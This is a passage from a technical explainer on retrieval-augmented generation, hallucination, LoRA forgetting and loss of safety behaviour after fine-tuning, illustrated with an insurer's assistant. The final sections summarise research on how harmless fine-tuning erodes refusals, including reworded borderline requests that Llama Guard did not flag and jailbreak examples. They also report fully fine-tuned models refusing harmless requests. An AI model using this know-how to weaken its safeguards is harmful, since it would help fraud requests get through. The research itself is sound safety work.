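| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |

The right-hand column matters most to an operator who has made a correct edit. The best of these models followed a correct document over their own wrong answer about 90% of the time. When the models failed, they more often gave an answer that matched neither source (6% to 17% of these cases) than kept their own wrong answer (4% to 7%).

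Wu and colleagues found that a model followed the document less often when it was more confident in its own answer. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. For every 10-point increase in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Implausible values also made models less likely to follow the document. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 without a document. It accepted a document that gave 30 and a false one that gave 45, but stayed with 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. A rise in the home excess from 250 to 400 pounds is proportionally about as large as the false change from 30 to 45 mg that GPT-4o accepted. If the insurer cut the excess to 25 pounds for a promotion, the model might be more likely to ignore the page.

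The researchers tried a fix that compares the model's confidence with and without the document and keeps the more confident answer. After they adjusted for the different spread of the two sets of probabilities, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It wrongly followed documents less often (10.7% instead of 30.4%) but wrongly ignored them more often (8.5% instead of 2.1%). This might suit a system that searches the open web, but for an insurer that maintains its own pages, the model would ignore four times as many corrections.

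### Newer models and longer passages

Two 2026 studies of newer models seem at first to disagree. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, changed one statement inside a passage to support a false answer. GPT-5.6 gave that answer to only about 20% of trivia questions, even when instructed to treat the documents as the main source of truth. When the instructions let it override the documents with its own knowledge, the rate was about 8%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 16% and 6%.

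Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly without documents, whereas GPT-5.5 knew just 62% of the answers in the other test. Zhou and colleagues also left the rest of each passage unchanged, so the remaining text could still point to the true answer. Jeripity Venkata gives this explanation for a similar disagreement in older research. Models kept their own answer about 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name inside an existing passage, but followed a fluently written false passage about 96% of the time.

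Both experiments used false documents, so following them counted as a mistake. A true edit that contradicts the model's training creates much the same conflict, so a low rate of following documents in these tests is reassuring about false documents but worrying about corrections. For facts that the model never learned, such as most of a company's internal rules, the higher figures are probably the better guide. Even so, the insurer should update the whole page when it changes the excess, because the page will contradict itself if a worked example further down still shows the company paying 130 pounds on a 380-pound bill.

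Facts that change over time, such as an excess that the insurer revises every year, may be the hardest to correct with a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that how hard it was for a document to alter the model's answer was better predicted by whether the fact changes than by how well known it was.

A model's earlier answers can also affect whether it follows a document. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.4% of the time, but when it had already answered the question and the sentence arrived in the next message, the rate was 84.0%. For the best-known third of the subjects, that rate was 71%. A support assistant that has already told a customer "250 pounds" may therefore repeat that figure even after the search brings up the right page.

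The operator's standing instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models in Jeripity Venkata's tests followed the document every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 still followed it 71% of the time. An insurer would want the first instruction, but it applies equally to any outdated page the search returns.

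### Outdated pages

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested models with genuine documents that were out of date. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with an official source for the old rule and the new one. They gave models an outdated document on questions the same models had answered correctly without help.

One outdated document turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones, even when the models were not told to trust it. When they were told to follow the document, these rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had answered 83 medical questions correctly, but it answered 74 of them incorrectly when given an outdated document. When the documents were up to date, four open models followed them in 97% to 100% of trials. These results support the premise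 that models follow the passage they receive, but they also mean that one outdated page that nobody removed can cause many wrong answers.

Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, asking once about a time before the rule changed and once about a time after. Dates alone rarely made the models switch answers. When the text stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47. Llama switched correctly in all 50 when a small table gave the same information. Smaller models improved much less. The models were choosing between two supplied answers, which is easier than writing a reply to a customer.

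Operators can also rank newer documents higher in the search results. In a store with one current document and two outdated ones per question, this reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top. This might happen if the insurer re-uploaded its old booklet and the store recorded the upload date.

When the search returns both old and new pages, the model's answer may follow either. *MillStone* (2025) summarises an earlier set of experiments, ConflictBank, in which models tended to follow evidence that agreed with what they had already learned, and larger models tended to follow whichever evidence came later in the input. A model that learned the 250-pound excess in training might therefore follow the 250-pound page, and the order of the passages could change the answer.

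### Unsupported claims

A model can take the right figure from the right page and still add something false, such as a claim that the insurance excess is waived for burst pipes. Researchers usually call unsupported claims hallucinations. Estimates of how often they occur differ widely, partly because researchers test different models and documents and count hallucinations in different ways.

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives figures from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which human readers marked every unsupported or contradictory passage. The figures cover only the question-answering part, which has 5,767 answers from six older models. Vectara, a retrieval company, tracks newer models. Its *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a method in which a language model marks the outputs, using human-marked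 examples as a guide, and the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists the results. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested questions on civil law and on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports on a Korean financial service with real customers.

| Test | System | Answers with unsupported or contradictory content |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | GPT-4 | 4.4% |
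| | Llama 2 7B | 51.2% |
| Vectara, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% |
| Legal questions, 2026 | GPT-5 with keyword search | 8.3% (civil law), 20.1% (GDPR) |
| Korean financial service | not named | about 21.9% |

The financial service is the closest to the insurer's assistant, but its hallucination rate is an extrapolation. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as errors of some kind. Specialists examined 434 of those and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of all answers. The estimate is sound only if the 434 were typical of the rest of the flagged answers.

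Some reports are much more favourable. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found average faithfulness, roughly the share of claims that the retrieved text supports, above 0.96 in six systems built on GPT-5.1. Each system answered 76 questions, and GPT-5.1 also graded the answers. Scoring each claim also gives a higher figure than scoring each answer as a whole. If each answer contains five claims and 4% of claims are unsupported at random, about 18% of answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

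Some faithfulness scores measure whether an answer contradicts the supplied text, not whether the text supports it. Using such a score, *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) obtained about 0.90 with every search method it tried, and 0.978 when the model was given no documents and so had no text to contradict.

Accuracy tests can also miss the problem. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored well on scientific questions, and GPT-5.5 picked out the relevant documents. But with irrelevant text mixed in, both models took most of their answers from what they had learned in training. An insurer's assistant that did this could pass every test in February, when the excess was still 250 pounds, and then give the old figure in March after the excess had changed.

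When the search finds little useful material, products differ in whether they answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* reports 54 such trials, in which Google's Gemini answered 53 times, OpenAI's retrieval system 12 times and CustomGPT.ai 9 times. How often a system makes things up therefore depends partly on a policy chosen by its supplier or operator. A system that declines more often will make fewer false claims but send more customers to the call centre.

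### Citations that don't support the answer

A model can cite a real document that does not support its claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that on one set of questions in ALCE, a 2023 test, even the best models lacked complete support from their citations half the time. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that in 2025 tests by Wu and colleagues, about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

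Newer models still make these errors. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked citations to biomedical papers and found that nearly all the papers existed, but some did not support the claims they were cited for. Two AI judges put that share at 15.9% and 10.6%. Their figures were 13.1% and 7.6% for DeepSeek-V4 and more than half for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1 supplied only 97 real citations. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

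A citation that doesn't support its claim can be a sign that the answer is out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, 27 of 33 citations failed to support the claim when the answer was out of date, compared with 6 of 694 when it was current. A program that checked each citation against its source would have caught most of the outdated answers with few false alarms. It wouldn't catch the insurer's old excess of 250 pounds, however, because the cited page does support that answer.

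### Training a model to use retrieved documents

Supporters of fine-tuning reply that training can repair many of these faults. On this view, an operator should train the model to read documents well and leave the facts in the store. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, short for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, proposed a recipe for this. Each training example contains a question, a passage that answers it, and several distractors, which are passages that don't help. The target answer reasons through the problem and quotes the useful passage word for word. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the training goal, the program maximises

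log P(reasoning with quotation, answer | question, right passage, distractors)

over all the examples. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements on medical questions, multi-hop questions and questions about software interfaces.

The training data take fairly little effort to make. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) divided its documents into 1,040 passages and generated one example from each, with one correct passage and two distractors. It included 300 passages from general documents to keep the model from becoming too specialized.

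Some RAFT examples contain only distractors, and *A Comparison of LLM Finetuning Methods & Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that these force the model to answer from its own knowledge. An insurer with changing prices would not want to teach this habit, because the prices the model learned may be out of date. For those examples, the insurer could instead write target answers in which the assistant says that it cannot find the figure.

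*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) trains models directly against unsupported claims by lowering the reward when signals inside the model suggest that an answer is unsupported. Compared with a rival training method, this reduced the share of RAGTruth answers with unsupported claims by 10.7 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 3.3 for Llama 2 13B. Both models are small, and a large commercial model may have less to gain.

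Training a model to use documents could also make it follow bad ones more readily. Zhou and colleagues tested several systems, including four search agents that their developers had trained by reinforcement learning. Even when allowed to override the documents, these agents gave the documents' false answer to about 38% of trivia questions they had previously got right, compared with about 24% for small general-purpose open models and about 10% for commercial models. The systems differed in other ways, and the researchers do not claim that the training caused the gap. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) concludes that existing fixes still make models rely too much on either the documents or their own memory.

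Fine-tuning a model on facts may make it less likely to follow a document that contradicts them. The training raises the probability the model assigns to those facts, and ClashEval found that models used a document less when they assigned a higher probability to their own answer. A model trained on an old insurance excess could therefore do worse than the base model once retrieval supplies the new one. An operator can check for this by giving both models the same questions and passages.

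The insurer could reduce this risk by varying the excess in its training pages, with 180 pounds in one example and 520 in the next, and making each target answer match its page. The model then can't get the answers right by memorising one figure. ClashEval mentions a similar 2021 proposal to train models on passages with substituted facts.

### The new excess with the old page still in the store

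On 1 March, a clerk adds a page with the £400 home insurance excess and forgets to remove the old page. The two pages share nearly every word, so their embeddings are almost identical and the search scores them about the same.

Suppose the insurer asks its hundred differently worded questions, all about losses after 1 March. The search returns both pages for 60 questions, only the new page for 15, only the old page for 15 and neither for 10. If the assistant answers "400 pounds" every time the search returns only the new page, 70% of the time when it returns both, and never in the other cases, it gets 15 + 42 = 57 questions right. If the insurer removes the old page and the search returns the new one for all 90 questions that had returned either page, an assistant that follows the page 97% of the time gets about 87 right. The split between pages is invented, but it shows how a page that nobody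 edited can keep a correct edit from taking full effect.

Removing the old page also removes the old excess, which the assistant may still need for losses before 1 March. A single page could give both figures and the dates when each applies. Explicit limits of this kind helped the large models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues. The home excess should have its own short passage on the page, so that the splitting program doesn't separate the figures from their dates or mix them with the travel policy.

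The insurer should also save the passages the model was given for each test answer. If the new page is missing from them, the problem is in the search or the store. If the page is there and the answer is still 250 pounds, the insurer can repeat the question in a fresh conversation with that page as the only document. An answer of 400 pounds would point to the other passages or the earlier messages, and a second answer of 250 pounds would point to the model or its instructions.

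## What fine-tuning changes besides its target

Suppose the insurer successfully trains its assistant to sort customers' messages into claims, complaints and renewals. The same model also summarises letters, adds up repair bills and answers questions about travel cover, and the insurer wants those abilities unchanged. Researchers use the term "forgetting" for the loss of earlier abilities through training.

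A LoRA adapter can change a model's behaviour a great deal, even though it often has less than 1% as many parameters as the model. Its small size is therefore not a good reason to expect, as many people do, that LoRA will protect against unintended changes.

### Why training on one task affects others

A language model uses the same weights for every input, whether it is sorting messages or doing arithmetic, so a change made for one kind of input also affects the others. The size of the effect depends on how much the inputs' internal representations have in common, as Kaplan and colleagues found with real and invented city names.

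A rank-1 adapter is the simplest case. Its matrix A is a single row of numbers, a, and its matrix B is a single column, b. For an input x, the adapter adds this to the layer's output:

α × (a · x) × b

Here a · x is the inner product of a and x. Suppose a is (0.6, 0.8), and a message about a claim enters the layer as the same two numbers. The inner product is 1, so the layer applies the full correction. If a repair bill enters as (1, 0), the inner product is 0.6, so the layer applies 60% of a correction meant for claims messages. The correction is zero only for an input at right angles to a, such as (0.8, −0.6).

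The rank limits how many patterns the adapter can respond to, but not how strongly it responds. Doubling α doubles the unwanted correction to the repair bill while the rank stays at 1. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model of attention, in which forgetting depended on the size of the low-rank update and the number of layers.

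### How researchers measure forgetting

Researchers usually look for side effects of fine-tuning by testing a model on unrelated tasks before and after training. They may measure its loss on general text, which can reveal changes too small to alter many test answers. They also train a model on several tasks in turn and then retest it on the early ones.

Scores on small tests can vary widely between runs of the same model. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, ran an unmodified Qwen3-8B model three times on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and it scored 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5%. A team that tested once before training and once after could therefore see a loss of more than 8 points even if training had not changed the model's ability. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, the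 three scores were within 0.1 points of each other.

Ashkboos and colleagues then trained the model with LoRA to classify 200,000 financial headlines. Five combinations of settings beat the original model on the headlines and on all three general tests. So LoRA can improve a target task without measurable harm elsewhere. But the researchers picked these five from a larger set after seeing the scores, and because GPQA is this noisy, some of them may have beaten the original model partly by luck.

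A lower score also doesn't always mean lost knowledge. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Full fine-tuning cut its score from 54.5% to 9.3%, while LoRA left it at 53.5%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the fully fine-tuned model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The researchers found that such models often refused harmless requests. The fully fine-tuned model's coding score fell only from 68.6% to 66.3%. When the training data also included ordinary instructions, full fine-tuning raised the MMLU score from 54.5% to 63.4%.

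The insurer would have to fix either fault. If the model has stopped answering, adding some ordinary examples to its training data may be enough, but lost knowledge is harder to restore.

### LoRA learns less and forgets less

Biderman, Portes and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on programming and on mathematics. For each subject, one set of runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and another used about 100 million tokens of instructions with answers. They adapted every layer at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each method.

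The target tests were HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, with school mathematics problems. The measure of forgetting was the average score on three multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and school science. The table shows results after training on 20 billion tokens of raw text or four passes through the instructions.

| Training data | Score | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
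|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | Target | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| | Unrelated tests | 63.5% | 62.6% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Mathematics, raw text | Target | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| | Unrelated tests | 63.7% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Code, instructions | Target | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| | Unrelated tests | 65.2% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| Mathematics, instructions | Target | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
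| | Unrelated tests | 61.6% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 59.0% |

The code results fit the paper's title well, except that rank 256 trained on instructions learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot far less. The mathematics results fit less well. On raw mathematical text, full fine-tuning scored 9 points higher than rank 256 on the target and did no worse on the unrelated tests. Biderman and colleagues note that this text contains many ordinary English sentences, which may have helped the model retain its other abilities.

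How much a model forgets also depends on how long it is trained. After two passes over a broad mixture of instructions, conversations and problems, the fully fine-tuned model scored 66.0% on the unrelated tests, slightly above LoRA at about 65%. After six passes its score had fallen to 62.1%, while LoRA at rank 16 scored 65.7%.

Full fine-tuning also reduced the variety of the model's output, which accuracy scores don't measure. When the researchers generated 50 programs for each coding problem, the fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct solutions than the base model, and the model trained with LoRA fell in between. An assistant with this fault might write nearly the same letter to every customer.

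Other comparisons show less of an advantage for LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused about the same amount of forgetting. Its explanation is that the base models could already translate, so neither method had to change them much. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA caused a substantial loss of earlier abilities. Penalising certain changes to the adapter recovered about 4 percentage points, though stronger penalties slowed or reduced learning of the new task.

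Models trained with LoRA may also forget less simply because they learn less of the target task and so change less. To rule this out, researchers have to compare models that learned the task equally well.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The two methods reached equivalent accuracy on six classification tasks, and LoRA caused less forgetting. But at some settings LoRA caused more, and the researchers traced much of its forgetting to a particular kind of change in the weights.

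To find it, they split each weight matrix into simple components. Each component has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors, and a strength, called a singular value. For example, a matrix that triples the first of two numbers and halves the second turns (2, 4) into (6, 2). It has two components, one for each number, with strengths 3 and 0.5. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has up to 4,096 components, and the strongest ones affect its output most.

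The researchers then compared the components before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the ten strongest components in each matrix closely resembled original ones, but after LoRA, some resembled none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions and define them as singular vectors whose similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. They found intruders in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256, but none in a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048.

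Models with more intruders also tended to forget more. Among RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates, the rank correlation between intruders and forgetting was 0.97 (1 would mean that a model with more intruders always forgot more). In Llama 2, the correlation was weaker, at 0.59.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In one Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced accuracy on the target task by 0.1% and forgetting by a third. Weakening original components of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause some forgetting. The two studies are not fully independent, however, because the Llama 2 models for code and mathematics came from Biderman's team.

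Mou and colleagues argue that their LoRA refusal adapter had small side effects because it worked mostly at right angles to the directions the base model already used. The harm from intruders complicates this explanation, because intruders are also unlike each original direction. An equal mixture of 4,096 original directions, for example, has a similarity of only 1/64 to each of them, but it can overlap considerably with an ordinary input, which is also a mixture of many directions.

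Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, also linked forgetting to the strongest components. They compared LoRA with five related methods, but not with full fine-tuning, and then restored groups of original components in the trained models. Restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting the most, on average, for all six methods. However, this repair is unreliable: for LoRA, it lowered mathematics accuracy by 1 point in Qwen2.5 7B and by 27 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

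LoRA may be most prone to forgetting when a model is trained repeatedly. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the model before the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite with BERT, another small model. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, although full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy (64.5% compared with 59.5%).

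Both models are small and predate chat assistants, so neither result is strong evidence about large current models. An insurer that adds a new adapter every quarter can keep the adapters separate instead of merging them, which avoids the problem Shuttleworth's team found.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines reported in September 2025 that LoRA can match full fine-tuning. Much of the apparent conflict with the claim that LoRA learns less comes from differences in how much data the adapter has to learn.

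Thinking Machines roughly estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per weight after long training, and that text contains around 1 bit of information per token. By these estimates, for a model of 8 billion weights, a rank-16 adapter with 44 million weights could store about 88 million bits, and a rank-256 adapter with 0.70 billion could store 1.4 billion. Biderman's 20 billion tokens of raw code would contain about 20 billion bits, some 14 times the larger adapter's capacity, so one would expect LoRA to fall behind full fine-tuning.

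The same arithmetic works less well for instructions. The code instructions came to 73 million tokens, which should just fit at rank 16 and fit easily at rank 64. Yet rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes, against 47.0% for full fine-tuning. Part of the gap may come from the choice of measure. Biderman's team ran the generated programs to see whether they worked, while Thinking Machines measured the loss in its main tests of this kind. A small difference in loss may produce a larger difference in how many programs work.

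Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning also depends on the training settings. Adapters on the large matrices outside attention did as well alone as with attention adapters added. LoRA's best learning rate was normally about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, but about 15 times for very short runs. When each training step used many examples, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

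Thinking Machines measured how well models learned the target task but did not report what the models forgot. Its results are compatible with those on intruder dimensions, since two models can learn equally well and forget different amounts. The three studies mostly describe different conditions. LoRA learns less well than full fine-tuning when the data exceed its capacity and can match it when they don't. LoRA usually forgets less, with exceptions at high learning rates and in long sequences of tasks.

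The advice on learning rates conflicts. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest rate at which training stays stable, because it gives the best scores on the target task. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that high rates produced more intruder dimensions, and that at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Four of the five successful runs by Ashkboos and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005, at the bottom of the range that Biderman's team found best for LoRA.

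The choice of which layers to train involves a similar trade-off. Adapting every layer improves learning, but in tests by Kaplan and colleagues, training only the attention matrices preserved more of the models' factual accuracy. An operator who chooses settings for the fastest learning may therefore get more side effects.

Advice on α is even harder to transfer. Shuttleworth and colleagues found much more forgetting with α fixed at 8 than with α at twice the rank, although target scores were equivalent. Yet four of the five successful runs on financial headlines used α = 8 at rank 32. The strength of the correction depends on α, the rank and the learning rate together, so a recommended value for one is of little use without the other two.

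### What 4-bit training adds

The 4-bit rounding in QLoRA slightly changes every matrix of the base model before training begins, which may make the model somewhat less capable regardless of the training data.

Older results disagree on whether QLoRA matches full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues summarise two studies from 2023. Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA matched full fine-tuning on MMLU after training the first Llama models on two instruction datasets. Later that year, Ivison and colleagues found that QLoRA did worse for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on tests that included MMLU, mathematics and programming.

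Neither comparison isolates the effect of 4-bit storage, because full fine-tuning differs from QLoRA in both rank and precision. If QLoRA does worse, either difference could be the cause. Even if it does equally well on MMLU, it may still have lost abilities that MMLU doesn't test. There is little evidence on how 4-bit training itself affects unrelated abilities, and most of it comes from models that are now several generations old.

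An operator can run the missing comparison on its own model. It would score the base model at 16 bits and at 4 bits, then train an adapter at each precision, using the same data and settings, and score both results. Suppose the 16-bit base model gets 64% on unrelated tasks, the 4-bit version gets 63%, and the 4-bit model with its adapter gets 60%. Rounding lowered the score by 1 point, and training lowered it by another 3. If the 16-bit model with its adapter gets 62%, training lowered its score by only 2 points, so training did slightly more damage on the rounded weights. Detecting differences this small would take thousands of questions. The operator should test at the precision it will use in service.

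### Two models with the same target score

In the experiments by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA at rank 256 reached its best coding score, 49.8%, after four passes through the instructions, and full fine-tuning reached its best, 49.7%, after eight. These scores are too close for a company to choose between the methods on coding alone. On the unrelated tests, however, the LoRA model scored 63.1% and the fully fine-tuned model 44.6%. Guessing would score about 33% on those tests, so the LoRA model was about 30 points above chance and the fully fine-tuned model about 11.

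The extra passes account for part of the gap, but full fine-tuning had already fallen to 51.2% after four passes. A company that chose the saved copy with the best coding score would have chosen the one from eight passes.

Two kinds of adapter can also perform similarly on the target task but affect other text differently. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on code with LoRA and with PiSSA, a variant whose matrices start from the strongest components of the base weights. The LoRA model solved 54.8% of one set of programming problems and the PiSSA model solved 53.9%, though PiSSA did better on another set. PiSSA raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.043, about four times LoRA's increase of 0.011. Both increases are small. They lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 4% for PiSSA and 1% for LoRA, so a customer might never notice the difference.

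LoRA does not always have fewer side effects than full fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code using each method. After LoRA, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were broadly harmful, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

A score of 94% on sorting messages is therefore not enough for the insurer to choose a model. It should save a copy after each pass through the training data, discard the copies that sort clearly worse than the best one, and compare the rest on letters, bills and travel questions. Stopping early may lower the target score very little. In the mathematics experiments by Biderman and colleagues, full fine-tuning scored 64.1% on the target after two passes and 64.2% after four. After sixteen passes, the target score was down to 59.9%, and the score on the unrelated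 tests had fallen from 59.9% to 55.9%.

If the insurer uses LoRA, it can also attach the sorting adapter only when a message needs sorting and send everything else to the base model. Training on sorting then can't affect how the assistant adds up a repair bill. This works less well for an adapter that sets the assistant's tone, because it has to stay attached for every answer a customer sees.

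## Safety behaviour after fine-tuning

Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant how to stage a burglary and claim for a television that never existed. The base model would probably refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. The model's refusals and cautions are its safety behaviour. The insurer's training examples are polite, helpful answers that contain nothing harmful but also no refusals. The adapter that sets the tone affects every answer customers see, including replies to requests like this one.

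Early experiments found that fine-tuning on harmless data could badly weaken a model's refusals. Later work on small current models mostly found smaller changes, and some models became safer. The result depends on the model, the data, how long the model is trained and how researchers measure harm. Training on openly harmful examples removes safeguards much more thoroughly, but few organisations would do that by accident.

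### The first results, from 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

| Training data | Model | Before training | After training |
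|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures differ between datasets because the researchers used each dataset's own system prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the harm, but more passes through the data did not always do so.

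Safeguards against requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most. An insurer should therefore report its fraud results separately, because an average over all kinds of harm could hide a severely weakened fraud safeguard.

### Why harmless training might weaken refusals

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several explanations from earlier research for why fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, it may depend on a small share of the weights, or fine-tuning data that resemble the safety training data may override it. More than one of these explanations could be true.

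The first-token explanation is that fine-tuning could weaken refusals by changing how a model's answers begin. An answer that begins "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, while one that begins "First, you" usually continues as help. Nearly all ordinary training examples open with help, so training on them could make helpful openings more likely for harmful requests too.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reworded harmless requests to make a model more inclined to refuse them, and measured the probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." Rewording typically made the sentence about ten million times as probable, and all of that increase came from the words "I can't". This shows that a refusal depends heavily on its opening words, but not that fine-tuning weakens refusals by making those words less probable.

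The evidence that safety behaviour depends on only a few weights is indirect. Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), each paired with a safe response. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 18.3% to 0.45% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.1% to 7.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. If a small change to the weights can add so many refusals, a small change might also remove them. But the safety behaviour that the developer originally trained into the model could depend on many weights.

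Wang, Hu and colleagues tested a version of the third explanation. They asked what happens when a model is trained to answer harmless requests that it refuses because they look harmful. They made four sets of 100 examples with identical answers but differently worded requests. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in each set, respectively. The models trained on these sets had average harm scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 on 520 harmful requests, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. Training on the original wording gave a score of 1.00. The researchers trained only one model on each set.

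With 1,000 such examples, the same model's score rose from 1.01 to 2.82. Llama Guard, an automatic filter, had flagged none of the training examples as harmful. The model's refusal rate on ordinary requests barely changed, from 3.0% to 3.5%, so an operator who tested only everyday questions would have missed the change. The effect was much weaker when the model could fit the examples by learning to ignore an obvious surface cue.

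To test whether the switch from refusing to answering caused the harm, the researchers also trained the model to refuse the same 1,000 requests. It then gave no harmful answers, but it also refused most or all harmless requests, so the researchers report the question as unresolved.

Home insurers have legitimate reasons to discuss how burglars force windows or how people fake claims. If the base model refuses some of these questions and the training examples answer them, those examples deserve the most care. The insurer can find them by asking the base model all its training questions before fine-tuning.

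*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes the damage as movement through the space of possible weights. The researchers trained one copy of a model on harmful data and took the difference from the original weights as a "danger direction", V. They then trained the original model on harmless data and calculated, at each step t,

drift(t) = (weights at step t − original weights) · V / |V|

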